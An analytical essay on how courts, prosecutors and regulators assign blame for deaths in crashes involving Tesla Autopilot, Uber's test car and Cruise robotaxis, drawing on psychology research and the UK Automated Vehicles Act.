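Unlike a civil jury, which can divide responsibility for a death between a driver and a manufacturer, a criminal jury can only find a defendant guilty or not guilty of manslaughter.

Jurors in Miami made that kind of division in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

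In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the blame to McGee. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, compensatory damages were about $129 million, and Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

The trial covered several of the same weaknesses as NHTSA's investigation. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, who testified that Autopilot was defective because Tesla knowingly let people use it where it was not designed to work. She believed Tesla had chosen not to restrict it by location in order to sell more cars. Tesla's own representative, Rubio-Blanco, the engineer from Riad's hearing, admitted in a deposition that in 2019 the company's automatic emergency braking,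 a backup system, would not operate in a collision at a T-junction.

In 2023, Tesla won two California jury trials over Autopilot crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). Tesla also turned down a $60 million settlement in the Florida case, presumably because it expected to do better in front of a jury.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would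 reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposes any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not be punished when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages reflect each party's share of responsibility for the harm, while punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, so a company responsible for a third of an accident can still deserve punishment for its part. A better question for the appeal is whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages under Florida law. The court could change the award on that ground and leave the jury's division of fault in place.

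The verdict seems to have made Tesla more willing to settle. Within weeks it reached a confidential agreement with the Gardena families, and Carrier Management (2025) reported that their case would continue against Riad and some of the other defendants. According to Electrek, Tesla has continued to settle suits over its driver-assistance systems since the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Settlements compensate families but keep juries from deciding whether the product was defective.

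California separately challenged Tesla's marketing and threatened to halt the company's sales in the state. Tesla had avoided that penalty by February 2026, according to a Claims Journal headline.

### Michael Butler and the data in the car

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, was making deliveries for DoorDash and had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is more capable than Autopilot but, despite its name, is also Level 2. According to the arrest affidavit described in Daily Maverick's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police that he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", and told paramedics that the car was on Autopilot.

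Tesla disputed this within days. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, wrote on social media that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Harris County prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July. Two weeks later, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed from the car's data that he had engaged the system and then overridden it with the accelerator at 100%. The NTSB has not yet determined the crash's probable cause.

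Butler may therefore have been right that the system was on but wrong that it was responsible for the speed. Prosecutors accused Riad of failing to intervene, whereas they say Butler caused the crash by intervening. If they are right, Butler's case is closer to ordinary dangerous driving than to a failure of supervision.

The accelerator data do not settle whether Butler committed manslaughter, which in Texas requires recklessness, because a log of the pedal's position cannot show whether a conscious person pressed it. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reported that tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches might suggest a motive for speeding up, but they are far from proving that he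 meant to press the pedal to the floor on a street with a 30 mph limit. Avila's family has sued both Butler and Tesla. In July, Covering Katy News reported that Butler was being held in jail on a $150,000 bond, with his next hearing set for 10 August.

In all these cases, the car's records of what the driver did were more reliable than the driver's memory. But the manufacturer often controls those records or is best able to interpret them, and it may itself be a defendant. Tesla's engineer testified about Riad's speed, hands and brakes while the victims' families were suing Tesla. His testimony may still be accurate, but an accused driver without access to the same data and expertise would struggle to challenge it.

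The Florida case shows why access to crash data matters. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered them. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Within days of the Texas crash, by contrast, a Tesla executive publicised data that favoured the company. Investigators there downloaded the car's data themselves, so the accelerator finding carries more weight than Tesla's word alone would.

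Even the federal regulator, NHTSA, relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for many of the later crashes in its Autopilot investigation. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can also stop a car from sending data.

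## Did the drivers take blame that belonged to others?

Vasquez and Riad may have taken the blame for other people's decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people who are blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

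Elish draws heavily on aviation. Designers, managers, regulators and software share control of a modern airliner, but American rules hold the pilot in command directly responsible, however much the autopilot flies. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed.

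Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they were pushing in opposite directions. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model because of icing. French investigators listed training and the system's feedback among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

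Elish does not think operators take blame that belongs to others after every accident. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software wrongly indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave more. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed a "computer mistake". The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault.

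The Tempe crash differed on both counts. Video of Vasquez looking down was public within days, and the police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault", but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Elish's idea predates the crash, since she posted a first version of her paper in April 2016. Her 2019 version discusses Tempe, but she wrote it before prosecutors charged Vasquez. She writes about how the public perceives blame rather than who is legally liable, though she expects those perceptions to influence the law through press coverage and official reports.

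People who apply the idea to Vasquez and Riad may mean that the drivers did nothing seriously wrong, or only that they took all the blame when others deserved some of it. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

### What each driver controlled

Vasquez had a wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and she could take over quickly when prompted. The NTSB found that about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had warned her when it first detected Herzberg, the same response time would still have left room to stop. Uber had designed the system not to give such a warning, but it had also told her to watch the road and not to wait for one.

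Vasquez had three weeks of training and knew the job. Uber's ban on phones was less prominent than it might have been, because it was part of a larger policy booklet and operators did not acknowledge it individually. Uber chose the route, the tasks and the staffing, and it gained from putting only one person in each car. Vasquez earned a wage and had little say in these decisions. Her case fits Elish's idea well on who designed the role and who profited from it.

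The idea fits Vasquez's case less well on control, because her control was "limited" only in the sense that human attention is limited. The Air France pilots were trying to save the plane with confusing information, whereas Vasquez was not looking at the information she had.

Riad had more control than Vasquez. No employer had put him in the car, and he chose when to use Autopilot and at what speed. He passed signs warning that the freeway was ending, and Tesla had told him in its instructions that he was the driver. Autopilot made his journey easier and helped Tesla sell cars.

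Tesla still designed the driver's supervisory role, and it had been warned about inattentive drivers. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. In February 2020, two months after the Gardena crash, the board's chairman said that five had replied and Tesla had not. That supports assigning some blame to Tesla, but it hardly excuses the Gardena driver, who let his car enter a city street at 74 mph.

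Only the drivers were prosecuted, but both companies faced civil claims and official criticism. Blaming Vasquez did little to protect the reputation of Uber's technology. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing eight days after the crash, and in 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

### Can anyone keep watching?

The best argument for the drivers is that nobody could have done their job well for long. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), which the NTSB cited, had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four in five when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch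 the gauges did far better, which counts against Uber's decision to give one person two jobs.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested a situation closer to the one in Tempe in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, then put a stationary car or a garbage bag in its path. Some participants got reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the reminders worked. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

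The design of the automation matters too. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people supervise a simulated car that silently failed and steered towards a motorcyclist. Drivers felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering, a trait that NHTSA had criticised in Autopilot. But each drive lasted under two minutes and the researchers had warned participants that the system might fail, so they were probably more alert than someone who has completed 72 uneventful laps.

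Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, thinks such research should have cleared Vasquez. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by treating her distraction as typical of people who monitor reliable automation, yet naming it as the probable cause and ranking Uber's failings below it. He suspects that investigators name whichever human acted last as the cause. He adds that the board did not even do this consistently, because Herzberg's walking into the car's path and the software's failure were just as close to the impact.

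Green is right that the board's ranking is hard to justify, and that many readers will take "probable cause" to mean "culprit". The contradiction Green sees is less clear, because complacency can explain why Vasquez stopped watching, and her failure to watch can explain why the car hit Herzberg. Green also faults the system for not asking her to take over in time, as a Level 3 car should, but Uber's safety drivers were not supposed to rely on such requests.

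His boldest claim is that the driver's looking away "had no effect on the outcome", because very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. In a police test at the scene, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The officer had an easier task than the driver did, since he or she was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

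But even a driver who saw Herzberg late could have slowed the car substantially. If a driver had noticed her 2.5 seconds before impact and taken 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have slowed from 44 mph to about 13 mph by the time it reached her, assuming the braking rate that police measured on that road and brakes that took hold at once. It actually hit her at 39 mph.

The track experiment gives Green some support, because more than a quarter of those drivers crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. If the same rate applied in Tempe, an attentive safety driver would probably have avoided the crash, but prosecutors might have struggled to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Vasquez's inattention caused the death. They did not have to prove this because she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

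Watching a show also differs from daydreaming because the driver has to decide to do it. The NTSB itself described Vasquez's longest look away from the road as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Complacency explains why such a choice comes to feel safe, but it is still a choice. This argument is weaker if, as her lawyers said, she was reading work messages.

The reported evidence against Riad does not establish where he was looking, so his attention may have drifted. That would make him less blameworthy than someone watching television. But a driver who chooses to travel at 75 mph takes on more responsibility for noticing where the freeway ends.

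### How people divide the blame

Psychologists have tested whether the public blames machines less than it blames human drivers. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. In the cases closest to Tempe and Gardena, the machine drove, the human was supposed to correct its errors, and both failed to act.

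Across cases in which the human and the machine had both failed, 786 online participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on 100-point scales of blame and causal responsibility. Much of the gap arose because participants were lenient towards the machine. When it was the main driver, they rated it 68 if a second machine was supervising it but 57 if a human was, although its mistake was the same.

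The gap narrowed in later versions of the experiment, to about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles and to less than 3 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read them. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers to push them to build safer cars, but a difference of less than 3 points is weak evidence for that.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger gap. Each of its 250 participants read about a driver who failed to take over when the car suddenly prompted them to. Participants rated the driver's responsibility more than 50 points out of 100 higher than that of either the car or its manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but did not shift any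 blame to the manufacturer for that reason. They also did not clearly distinguish between a driver who was reading the news on the car's screen and one whose mind had wandered. The law can draw that distinction, because deliberate distraction is better evidence of gross carelessness.

People do not always favour machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers, whether or not the situation was difficult. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reported three studies, with 628 participants, of humans and machines that acted independently of each other. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, human or machine.

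Humans seem to receive the extra blame mainly when they work with a machine, and this happens outside cars too. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described to participants bank lending teams that had made harmful mistakes. Participants gave a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the employee's teammate was an AI system rather than another person, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to decide. They did this even when they had to imagine being the employee.

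In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people oversaw an AI system that gave them between one and six ways to intervene. Participants with fewer options, and so less control, did not assign more responsibility to the system or its developer, which is close to what Elish would predict.

None of this explains the two convictions, because no jury decided either case. Prosecutors chose the defendants under laws that make it much easier to charge a driver than a manufacturer. The Miami verdict against Tesla, which split responsibility between the driver and the carmaker, is a better guide to how jurors assign blame when they hear real evidence.

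### Other ways to place criminal responsibility

Prosecutors cannot charge a driver if the car has none. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

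In November 2024 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company admitted doing so, agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors would eventually drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms. They did not charge the company over how the taxi had driven.

The Cruise case shows that a company developing automated cars can face a criminal charge, but that it is much easier to charge one over its crash reporting than over the crash itself. Cruise had a specific duty to report the crash, and prosecutors could compare its report with its own video. To charge the company over the dragging, they would have had to trace a software fault to someone's criminal negligence, which is usually difficult.

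Britain has tried to settle the question in advance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car behaves. A person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. That immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and allows enough time to do so. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

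Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false or misleading information, and a more serious offence in cases of death or serious injury. If an authorised car drives badly, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the Act does not create a corporate offence of causing death by dangerous driving. Its harshest penalties for companies are for misleading regulators, which was also the conduct prosecuted in the Cruise case.

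The immunity depends on regulations that ministers must make first. In June 2025 the government said it would fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable the immunity is not yet in force.

The Act would not have protected either driver anyway, because its immunity covers only people who are allowed to stop watching the road. It counts a car as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Both drivers had to do this, Riad because Autopilot is driver assistance and Vasquez because Uber's system was still being tested. The Act's marketing rules might have affected Tesla, since they prohibit advertising that is likely to confuse drivers about whether a car can safely drive itself.
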